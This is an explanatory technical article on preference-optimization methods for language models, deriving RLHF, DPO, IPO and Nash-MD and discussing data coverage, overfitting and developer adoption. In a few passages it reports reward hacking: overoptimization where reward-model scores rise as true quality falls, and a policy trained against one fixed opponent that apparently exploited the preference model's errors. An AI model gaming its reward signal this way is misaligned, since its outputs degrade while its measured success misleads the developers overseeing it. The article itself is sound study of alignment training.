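# Preference optimization algorithms derived from theory, and whether model developers use them

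## What do RLHF and DPO optimize, and what did theorists object to?

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. By then, a developer has taught the model to predict text from a very large corpus and has fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. Comparisons are useful at this point because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, judgments about which of two answers is better are often easier to collect than expert answers.

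The older of the two main methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns the comparisons into a numerical reward and then trains the model to earn a high reward. OpenAI trained InstructGPT and GPT-4 this way. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, trains the model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward. Theorists soon found weaknesses in both methods and derived new ones to fix them. The new methods raise two questions, whether they mathematically fix those weaknesses and whether the organisations that build language models have used them.

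### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, a winner and a loser. Usually the fine-tuned model writes both responses, and an annotator (a person or, often, a stronger language model) picks the better one. Annotators give no scores and they disagree, so a training method needs some account of how they choose.

The usual account is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt has a single number attached to it, a reward r(y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

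P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A reward difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%.

Two features of this formula are important later. It depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no probability. It also never gives a probability of exactly 100% when the difference in reward is finite.

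### The RLHF objective

RLHF has two stages. In the first, the developer trains a reward model so that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. In the second stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to raise the scores.

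In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, written π, and mean by it a probability distribution: π(y) is the probability that the model gives response y to the prompt. The model as it stood before preference training is the reference policy, π_ref. The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to responses like those in the reward model's training data, the only ones it scores accurately, and to prevent the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. When the penalty fails, the result is overoptimization, which *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes as a decline in the true quality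 of the responses while their score under the reward model keeps rising.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each with probability 0.5. If a new policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, its divergence from the reference is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). A policy identical to the reference has a divergence of 0, and one that always answers A has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69.

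Now let A have reward 1 and B reward 0, and set β to 1. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty. The 90:10 policy has an average reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.37, for a total of 0.53. Always answering A gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.31. The best policy is between the reference policy and always answering A, and with a smaller β it would be closer to the latter.

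The average in the definition is taken over responses drawn from π, the policy being trained. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) emphasize in *The Importance of Online Data* that computing or reducing the penalty therefore requires fresh samples from the current model, which RLHF already draws but DPO does not.

### From the objective to DPO

RLHF takes a lot of compute because the developer has to train several models and generate text throughout the reinforcement learning stage. Rafailov and colleagues call the procedure "complex and often unstable". They avoid this procedure through a four-step derivation that starts from the exact solution to the objective above.

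**Step 1: find the best policy.** Since KL is itself an average over responses from π, the whole objective is the average of r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum Z. Dividing by Z makes it a proper distribution and changes the quantity to be minimised only by a constant, log Z, on which the choice of π has no effect. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is

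π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

In words, you get the best policy by multiplying each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with A and B, the factors are e and 1, and the best policy gives A with probability 0.73. Its total is 0.62, higher than for any policy tried above.

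The formula is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and there are far too many to enumerate.

**Step 2: turn the formula around.** Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

So the reward of a response is β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. In the example, A's log-ratio is 0.38, B's is −0.62 and log Z is 0.62, so the formula returns the original rewards, 1 and 0.

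**Step 3: compare two responses.** The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both contain β log Z, so it cancels, and the intractable sum is gone. What remains is β times the log-ratio gap:

gap = log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)].

**Step 4: fit the policy to the data.** The probability of the annotator's choice is now σ(β × gap), an expression that contains the policy and no reward model. The developer trains the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

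−log σ(β × gap).

This is the DPO loss, a logistic loss of the kind engineers use for yes-or-no classifiers. Computing it takes a few lines of code.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every gap is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. With β at 0.1, a gap of 20 lowers the loss to 0.13. Each training step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with a larger weight when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO, and matched or beat RLHF on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

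The loss depends only on the gap between the winner and the loser, so the gap can widen while the winner's probability falls, as long as the loser's falls faster. Nathan Lambert reports in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that this happens in real training runs. Some of the lost probability can shift to responses that appear in no preference pair.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) restates that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model is the best possible one. This result assumes unlimited data. With a finite set of preference pairs, the two methods can differ, and how much they differ depends on where the pairs came from.

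### Offline training, online training and coverage

Offline training, which includes DPO in its original form, uses a fixed set of preference pairs. Online training keeps collecting new pairs from the current model. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version, online DPO, as a loop that fits the policy to all the pairs so far with the DPO loss, samples two responses from the new policy, has an annotator mark the one they prefer, and adds the pair to the collection.

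Ordinary RLHF has features of both online and offline methods, and papers classify it differently. Song and colleagues call it online because its reinforcement learning stage samples from the current model. But the reward model that scores those samples was trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, and no annotator reviews the new responses to correct its mistakes. Xie and colleagues therefore treat this form of RLHF as offline.

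In the theory, the most important property of the data is coverage, which is how much probability the policy that generated the data gives to the responses a target policy would produce. Theorists measure it by the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), where a lower ratio means better coverage. For example, a prompt might again have two responses, with the reference policy now answering A with probability 0.999 and B with probability 0.001. The ratio is then about 1 for a policy that always answers A and 1,000 for one that always answers B.

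If the developer collects 100 pairs from the reference policy, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains B. In that case, both responses in every pair are A, so the log-ratio gap is zero whatever the policy does. The DPO loss is then 0.69 for every possible policy, so it does not penalize even a policy that always answers B.

A real language model is more complicated because its responses share parameters, so training on some of them shifts the probabilities of others, which can help or hurt. Song and colleagues show that these shifts can lead DPO to good responses outside the data, but they prove that DPO has no general guarantee of reaching the best policy unless the data have global coverage, meaning that the ratio stays below some bound for every policy and every response. This is a very strong requirement for language models. If a response has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words)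 and the reference policy gives each one a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰.

Song and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough for RLHF, namely that the data cover the policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. This is because RLHF measures the divergence on the model's own samples and can limit it. In the example, a policy within a divergence of 0.1 can give B a probability of at most about 3.7%, so the ratio can't exceed about 37. DPO doesn't limit the divergence this way, and its policies can end up with infinite KL divergence from the reference, even though Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from an objective with a KL penalty.

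The KL penalty does not fully protect against reward model errors, however. Suppose the reference policy gives response B a probability of 0.1%, and B is worse than A, but the reward model rates B one point higher because it was never trained on a comparison involving B. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 96%, despite the reward model's lack of data. With β at 1, it gives B only 0.3%, which is safe, but it would give B the same 0.3% if B really were better, so the policy could hardly learn.

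Collecting new pairs from the current model would solve the problem if the model ever produced B. Each round of online DPO draws two responses, so B appears about once in 500 rounds. Until then, every pair contains only A and the policy doesn't change. If B's probability were one in a billion, it would practically never appear, even if any annotator would immediately recognise it as the better answer. Xie and colleagues stress that this problem is separate from the one that offline methods have. Here the model learns from its own new samples and still fails.

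### The objections and the algorithms they led to

Three objections to RLHF and DPO each led to a new algorithm.

- Azar and colleagues objected that the KL penalty loses its force when annotators prefer one response to another with near certainty, and they derived IPO (identity preference optimization), which keeps the penalty effective in that case.
- Xie and colleagues objected that a model which merely samples from itself may never come across the good responses that its reference policy rarely gives, and they derived XPO (exploratory preference optimization), which adds an exploration bonus to online DPO.
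- Huang and colleagues objected that KL is too weak a guard against errors in the learned reward on poorly covered responses, and they derived χPO (chi-squared preference optimization), which adds a stronger penalty.

These algorithms are theory-derived in that each one's loss comes from a formal analysis of a flaw in an earlier method. DPO is a borderline case. Its loss is also derived formally, but Rafailov and colleagues set out to make RLHF simpler and less computationally demanding, and they kept its objective. Many later DPO variants also had practical aims. ORPO and SimPO, for instance, drop the reference policy so that the developer doesn't have to run a second model. HyPO is clearly theory-derived. Song and colleagues based it on their own coverage result, adding to offline DPO a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the model. It beat DPO in their summarization and chat experiments.

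### Grades of adoption

"Adoption" can mean several things, and weak forms are easily mistaken for strong ones. A developer has tested an algorithm if it tried the algorithm in its own work, even if it then chose another. It has used the algorithm if it trained a released model with it. An algorithm is standard if most developers use it. Citations in papers and support in software libraries are evidence of interest in an algorithm, but they don't show that a developer has tested or used it, or that it is standard.

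DPO is the natural standard for the top grade. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert lists Zephyr-β (October 2023), Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron-4 340B among the popular models trained with DPO or a variant of it. An algorithm can also lose its standing. In a later lecture, Lambert still finds DPO in recent open models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, but he judges that it produces a solid model rather than the best one, and that most laboratories now have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

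## What does IPO change, and does it cure DPO's overfitting?

Identity preference optimization (IPO) keeps DPO's procedure but replaces its logistic loss with a squared one. DPO's loss keeps falling no matter how wide the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected responses becomes, while IPO's loss is lowest at a target gap and rises on either side of it. Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published IPO in October 2023, five months after DPO. It fixes the flaw they had found in DPO, that β can lose all influence over the best policy. But it does not guarantee that the trained model stays near its reference policy, mainly because real preference data cover so few of the possible responses.

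### One objective for RLHF and DPO

Azar and colleagues began with a general objective called ΨPO, after the Greek letter psi. It looks like the RLHF objective, except that a function of preference probabilities takes the place of the reward. The best policy is the one that maximises

average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy being trained, and y′, the response it is compared with, comes from μ, the policy that generated the responses in the data. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and each choice of Ψ gives a different training method.

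If the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of q. Under this model, the probability that y beats y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function, so its log-odds are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over opponents y′ gives r(y) minus the opponents' average reward. That average is the same for every y, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Dropping it leaves the RLHF objective, which has the same optimal policy as DPO.

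The log-odds come from the Bradley–Terry model, and nobody chose them as a sensible way to value preferences. They value preferences oddly. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to the log-odds. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, even though that would change the outcome of fewer than one comparison in a hundred. The log-odds become infinite when the chance of winning reaches 100%.

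### How β loses its effect

Suppose again that a prompt has two responses, A and B, and that the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If a share p of annotators prefers A, the optimal log-ratio gap is the log-odds of p divided by β. To keep A's probability from going above 0.6, a developer needs a β of about 5.4 if 90% of annotators prefer A, 11 if 99% do, and 17 if 99.9% do. If all of them prefer A, the optimal gap is infinite for any finite β, and the best policy always answers A.

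A small sample of annotators is often unanimous even though annotators as a group rarely are. Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer to another. If three people compare the two, there is a 51% chance that all three choose the better response. If only one person compares them, the recorded preference is always 100% one way or the other, and one time in five it favours the worse response. When that happens, the DPO optimum excludes the better response entirely. One label per pair is normal, since the vast majority of preference datasets either use a single annotator or publish only an aggregate verdict, according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024).

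The DPO loss shows the same thing, since it approaches zero as the gap grows but never reaches it. Changing β only changes how wide the gap must be for the loss to reach a given value.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) confirms the diagnosis for data with one label per pair. In that case, the minimum of the DPO loss does not depend on the reference policy at any value of β, whereas the minimum of the IPO loss does. But in a simulation of three responses with known preference probabilities between 0 and 1, the DPO policy moved back to the reference as β grew, as it should. The problem therefore comes from combining log-odds with one-sided data, and DPO with many labels per pair would largely avoid it.

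### Why RLHF is less exposed

RLHF has the same optimum as DPO, so in principle it has the same overfitting problem. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model protects against it. Fitting a one-sided label perfectly would require an infinite difference between the two rewards, and real reward models don't reach that, partly because developers regularise them during training.

Suppose the reward model rates A five points above B. The reinforcement learning stage then works with a finite difference, so β can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference. Starting from the uniform reference, the best policy gives A a probability of 99.3% at β = 1 and 62% at β = 10. The policy stays close to the reference because the reward model underfits the labels. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this protection.

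### Deriving the IPO loss

The remedy was to change Ψ. Any bounded function would stop a certain preference from overwhelming the KL penalty, and Azar and colleagues chose the simplest, Ψ(q) = q. This is the identity function, which gives the method its name. The objective becomes

average win rate against μ − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The win rate of a response, w(y), is the probability that it beats another response drawn from μ. It replaces the reward and always lies between 0 and 1. It is defined whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is true, which later methods such as online IPO and SRPO exploit. A developer could maximise this objective with ordinary RLHF, using w(y) as the reward, but that would again require a reward model and reinforcement learning, both of which IPO's derivation avoids.

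**Step 1: find the best policy.** The solution has the same form as before, with w(y) as the reward:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(w(y)/β) / Z.

Comparing two responses removes Z, as it did for DPO, and leaves a condition on the log-ratio gap between them:

gap(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′)) / β.

Two win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the optimal gap can never exceed 1/β.

**Step 2: turn the condition into a loss.** The policy should satisfy this equation for every pair, so the natural loss is the average squared error,

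[gap(y, y′) − (w(y) − w(y′))/β]²,

over pairs drawn from μ. It is zero for the optimal policy. Azar and colleagues prove that no other policy minimises it, as long as μ and π_ref give positive probability to exactly the same responses.

The third step of the derivation replaces win rates with labels, because measuring a win rate takes many comparisons and a typical dataset has only one label for each pair. The key result is that one label is enough, since replacing w(y) − w(y′) with 1 if y won and 0 if it lost changes the expected loss only by a constant.

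The label can replace the win-rate difference when averaged over the whole distribution, even though the two don't match for individual pairs. Two evenly matched responses, for example, have a win-rate difference of 0, while their label averages 0.5. The replacement works because the gap is a difference between two terms, s(y) − s(y′), where s(y) is the log-ratio log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. When you expand the square, the only term that involves both the label and the policy is the product of the label and the gap. Averaging single results over many opponents gives each response's win rate, so the label that multiplies s(y) becomes w(y), and the label that multiplies s(y′) becomes 1 − w(y′). Since y and y′ come from the same distribution, the two parts combine into the average of s(y) × (2w(y) − 1). The original version, with true win rates, gives the same expression because the average win rate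 is one half.

**Step 4: use each label twice.** A record that y beat y′ is also a record that y′ lost to y. Each preference pair therefore contributes two squared errors, (gap − 1/β)² and gap². The first is smallest at a gap of 1/β and the second at a gap of 0, so their sum is smallest halfway between. Up to a constant factor and an added constant, what is left is the IPO loss, the average over all preference pairs of

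(gap − 1/(2β))².

The IPO loss takes no more code than the DPO loss. At β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5, and the two losses compare as follows.

| Log-ratio gap | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 225 |

The two columns use unrelated scales, so only the pattern within each one matters. When the gap exceeds 5, DPO training still widens it, while IPO training narrows it.

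### The two-response case

In the earlier example of A and B with a uniform reference, if every annotator prefers A and the data also come from a uniform policy, A is compared with B half the time and with itself half the time. A always beats B, and a comparison with itself counts as a tie, so A's win rate is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. The optimal gap is 0.5/β, and the optimal policy gives A a probability of σ(1/(2β)).

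That comes to 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. It approaches 0.5, its value under the reference policy, as β grows, and approaches 1 as β shrinks toward zero. DPO gives exactly 1 for every β.

The two methods also differ when annotators disagree. If a share p of the labels favours A, the optimal gap for IPO is (2p − 1)/(2β), compared with log-odds divided by β for DPO. With β = 1, the results are:

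| Share preferring A | DPO: gap | DPO: probability of A | IPO: gap | IPO: probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 100% | infinite | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Going from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference to IPO, as Azar and colleagues intended. The table also shows that the same β constrains IPO much more tightly than DPO, so comparing the two methods at equal β gives only weak evidence of which is better.

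### The toy experiments

These calculations use exact optimal policies. To check that gradient-based training behaves the same way, Azar and colleagues ran small simulations with three responses, a, b and c, and a policy with three adjustable numbers. The dataset contained one comparison of each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained the policy for 18,000 steps at several values of β and repeated each run with 10 random seeds.

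DPO ended up always answering a, whatever the value of β, while IPO still produced all three responses when β was large. Results varied so little between seeds that the confidence intervals are hard to see in the plots. The IPO result agrees with the exact solution. For these data, with a uniform reference and β = 1, the IPO loss is smallest when a, b and c have probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

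Azar and colleagues also argue that DPO pushes the probability of a response that never wins towards zero, again regardless of β. They expect this to be common in real data, because when a dataset is small and the number of possible responses is vast, most responses in it appear only once or twice, and many of those lose each time. The argument is sound, but their experiment is hard to interpret. The data they list for it are two contradictory judgments on a and b, with no comparison involving c. Neither loss would then depend on c's parameter, so these data can't explain the reported difference between the methods.

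Azar and colleagues' last simulation compares four responses. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and the fourth 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO favoured the first, which they attributed to its 99% win rate against the second.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. If every pair is equally common in the data, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their overall win rates, which are 0.69 for the fourth response and 0.50 for the first. The exact minimum of the DPO loss would then favour the fourth response too, so the loss function alone doesn't explain the reported choice.

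Azar and colleagues supported IPO with proofs and these simulations, and left training a language model to future work. Others have since benchmarked IPO on language models, and the developer Cohere has tested it.

### Is one target right for every pair?

IPO's squared loss has a single target, so it treats all winners alike, whether they are slightly better than the loser or far better. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) says this strengthens the training signal for pairs whose true difference in reward is small and weakens it for pairs whose true difference is large. In Bradley–Terry terms, IPO treats every labelled pair as though 62% of annotators preferred the winner. Several labels on the same pair would correct this, because disagreement lowers the optimal gap, but most datasets don't have them.

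The target is also relative to the reference policy, so reaching it need not make the winner more likely than the loser. Chen and colleagues prove that a model with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference policy favours the loser by a log-ratio of more than 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, zero loss means the winner's probability relative to the loser's has risen by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the reference policy made the loser 1,000 times as likely as the winner, the trained model would still make it about 7 times as likely. Such ratios are quite possible for long responses. Chen and colleagues suggest setting each pair's margin according to how the reference policy ranks it.

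How much this counts against IPO depends on whether preference training should reverse such rankings. In practice, DPO reverses few of them. When Chen and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings by the time its loss on held-out data was lowest. They also found that the model's rankings and the quality of its text, as judged by GPT-4, improved together early in training. As the model moved further from the reference, its rankings kept improving but its text got worse. This supports limiting how far the model moves, even if some rankings stay wrong.

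Hu and colleagues object to uniform treatment for a different reason. Both DPO and IPO pull the model away from the reference policy even where that policy is already good, because both losses fall as the gaps widen from 0. If 80% of annotators prefer A and the reference policy already gives A a probability of 0.8, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives A 0.84 under IPO and 0.94 under DPO. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in a broad family containing both methods can improve the policy on prompts it handles badly while leaving it unchanged on prompts it handles well. However, they judge a policy by whether it gives responses in proportion to how much people prefer them. RLHF doesn't aim for that either, so their objection applies more to the shared objective than to IPO's fix for it.

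Hu and colleagues also warn that IPO can destabilise training, because the target 1/(2β) becomes very large when β is small. But they leave out a factor of β that Azar and colleagues recommend putting in front of the loss. With that factor, the initial pull on the gap is equally strong for every β, so a small β is less likely to destabilise training.

### A ratio between two responses is not a distance from the reference

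*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the original claim that IPO's squared loss regularises the policy towards its reference by discouraging large changes in the log-ratio between two responses. The most serious theoretical objection comes from Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), who argue in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that limiting changes in this ratio does not limit the change in either response's probability, which can fall under IPO as it can under DPO.

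For example, suppose the reference policy gives the winner a probability of 0.4, the loser 0.4 and a third response 0.2, and the third response appears in no preference pair. At β = 1, the IPO loss is zero when the winner is 1.65 times as likely as the loser. A policy with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 meets this condition at a KL divergence of 0.02 from the reference. A policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.92 also meets it, at a divergence of 1.22, but nearly always gives the response that no annotator has judged.

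Azar and colleagues describe a similar case in an appendix, where the data leave out one of three responses and infinitely many policies minimise the loss. Their uniqueness theorem excludes this case by assuming that the data policy and the reference policy cover the same responses. That assumption holds with unlimited data sampled from the reference policy, but with a finite dataset it fails for almost every prompt, because the data contain only two of an astronomical number of possible responses. Like DPO, IPO trains without fresh samples from the model, so it inherits the coverage problem that Song and colleagues identified in DPO.

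The simulations don't show the problem because training starts at the reference policy and each response has its own parameter, so the parameters of responses outside the data never change. In a language model, responses share parameters, so the probability of unseen responses can drift.

Even with full coverage, IPO's solution depends on how often each response appears in the data, because a response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. A majority prefers A to each alternative, but if the three responses are equally common in the data, A's win rate is 0.51 and B's is 0.66, so IPO ranks B first. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed way of sampling responses, some set of preferences produces this kind of failure. A sampling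 scheme suited to the preferences would avoid it, but choosing one requires some prior knowledge of the preferences. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, IPO ranks responses correctly under any sampling scheme. DPO would also rank B first in this example, so the result is not a reason to prefer DPO to IPO.

### Could early stopping do the same job?

DPO training would produce an infinite gap only if it ran forever, which it never does. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can curb the overfitting. When there are only two responses, early stopping can even reproduce the protection that they credit to RLHF's reward model. If a developer stops DPO when β × gap reaches 5, the resulting policy is the one RLHF would derive from a reward model that scores the two responses five points apart.

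Developers can use the loss on held-out preference pairs to decide when to stop training. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia with DPO for five passes over the data, and in most runs this loss was lowest after the first pass. A developer who kept the model from that point would have stopped well short of the extreme policies in the simulations.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that real DPO models still resemble their reference policies, and more closely when β is larger, because of early stopping and similar constraints, such as a penalty on large weights. However, the equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that training reaches the unconstrained minimum of the loss, and they prove that the two methods can have different solutions once a constraint applies. In a simulation, they added the same penalty to both methods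 and found that the resulting policies moved further apart as the penalty grew. They note that IPO may be affected similarly, since its derivation makes the same assumption.

Early stopping also ends training for every pair at the same time, when the gaps may already be very wide on easy pairs and still narrow on hard ones. The IPO loss narrows any gap that exceeds the target, which the developer sets through β before training.

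## What if preferences cannot be reduced to a single reward?

RLHF and DPO rank responses by a single number, the reward, and IPO ranks them by another, the win rate. Some patterns of preference don't fit any such ranking. In December 2023 a Google DeepMind team that included several of IPO's inventors proposed instead to train a policy that no other policy beats on average.

### A cycle that no reward can fit

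Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three annotators who each rank three responses consistently. From best to worst, the first annotator's order is C, A, B; the second's is B, C, A; and the third's is A, B, C. The group's preferences form a cycle, because two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

No Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce these preferences, because A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A. Each two-to-one preference requires a reward difference of log 2, or 0.69, so the three differences would have to sum to 2.08, but differences around a loop always sum to zero. If the three responses are equally common in the data, the best fit gives them all the same reward and predicts a 50% chance for every comparison.

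Small changes in the population can then change which response is chosen. Munos and colleagues describe a similar cycle among three types of people, one slightly rarer than the others. The Bradley–Terry fit gives one response a slightly higher reward, so maximising reward means always giving that response, even though people prefer another response to it about two times in three. If the rare type becomes slightly more common than the others, maximising reward means always giving a different response.

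This comparison is somewhat unfair to RLHF because it leaves out the KL penalty. If the rare type makes up 32.3% of the population, the reference policy is uniform and β is 0.1, RLHF with the penalty would give the three responses similar probabilities of about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so there would be little jump.

A second problem is that the best-fitting rewards can depend on which policy generated the responses. Munos and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. They therefore replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and outputs the probability that the first is preferred. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, this model learns the same probabilities however the developer sampled the responses.

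The paper doesn't measure how often preference cycles occur in real annotations. On a dataset of summaries, its preference model matched human choices about 78% of the time, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size, so a single reward loses little accuracy on that task.

### The policy that no other policy beats

Let P(π beats π′) be the probability that a response from π beats a response from π′. Munos and colleagues look for the policy that maximises

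the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of P(π beats π′).

A policy ties with itself, so its minimum win rate against any policy can't exceed one half. The minimax theorem guarantees that some policy reaches one half. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. Voting theorists call it a minimax winner. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) adopts the same goal and motivates it with a cycle in which every preference is certain.

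For the three annotators, the equilibrium is easy to compute. Let a policy give A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. The chance of beating a response from this policy is

- 1/2 + (b − c)/6 for a rival that always answers A,
- 1/2 + (c − a)/6 for a rival that always answers B,
- 1/2 + (a − b)/6 for a rival that always answers C.

The three fractions sum to zero, so unless all are zero, at least one is positive, and the corresponding rival wins more than half the time. The only unbeatable policy gives each response with probability 1/3. A policy that always answers A loses to C two-thirds of the time.

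When a majority prefers one response to each alternative, the equilibrium always gives that response. In the earlier example, 51% of annotators preferred A to each alternative, but IPO ranked B first. The equilibrium would always give A. Whether that is better is debatable, since A's majorities are very thin.

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, and they prove that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

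π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(w(y)/β) / Z,

where w(y) is the win rate of y against π itself. IPO's solution has the same form, except that it measures the win rate against the fixed policy that generated the data. With only two responses, this makes no difference. If a share p of annotators prefers A to B, A's win rate exceeds B's by p − 1/2 against any mix of the two, so IPO and the equilibrium coincide. They can differ only when there are three or more responses.

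### Nash-MD

Self-play, the obvious way to find the equilibrium, trains the policy to beat its current self. When preferences form a cycle, the policy can cycle too. If it mostly answers A, it learns to answer C, then B, then A again. An older method, fictitious play, trains the policy against the average of all its past versions. That average converges, but a developer would have to store and run many copies of a language model.

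Nash-MD (the MD stands for mirror descent, a standard optimisation method) needs only the current policy and the reference policy. Each update has two steps. The first mixes the two policies into an opponent,

π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ηβ) × π_ref(y)^(ηβ),

where η is the learning rate and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The second step multiplies each response's probability under the mixture by a factor that grows with its win rate against the mixture:

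π_new(y) ∝ π_mix(y) × e^(η × P(y beats π_mix)).

Munos and colleagues prove that with a suitably shrinking learning rate, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T updates is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, this bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 updates. It applies to the final policy, so averaging over earlier policies is unnecessary.

The proof assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities. For language models, Munos and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. The reward comes from the preference model's comparison of a response from the current policy with one from the mixture. Sampling whole responses from the mixture isn't feasible, so they mix the two models' predictions one token at a time. This gives a different distribution, and they leave the effect of that difference to future work.

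Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarization, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. When the reference policy had a weight of 0.125 in the mixture, Nash-MD beat RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons and self-play in 59.2%. Its win rate against RLHF fell to 51.9% at a weight of 0.25 and 28.4% at 0.75. They say they did not set out to show that one method is superior, partly because RLHF used a reward model and Nash-MD used a preference model.

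Munos and colleagues trained one policy solely to beat the fixed reference policy. It did so in 94% of comparisons, the lowest figure for any method, and it beat RLHF in only 15%. They suspect that it learned to exploit the preference model's errors in comparisons with that one opponent.

### Why IPO on fresh pairs amounts to self-play

In March 2024, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, also from Google DeepMind, connected IPO, which fits a supervised loss to a fixed dataset, with Nash-MD, which uses reinforcement learning to solve a game. If both responses in every pair come from the current policy, IPO measures win rates against that policy. Training can then converge only to a policy that satisfies the equilibrium condition above.

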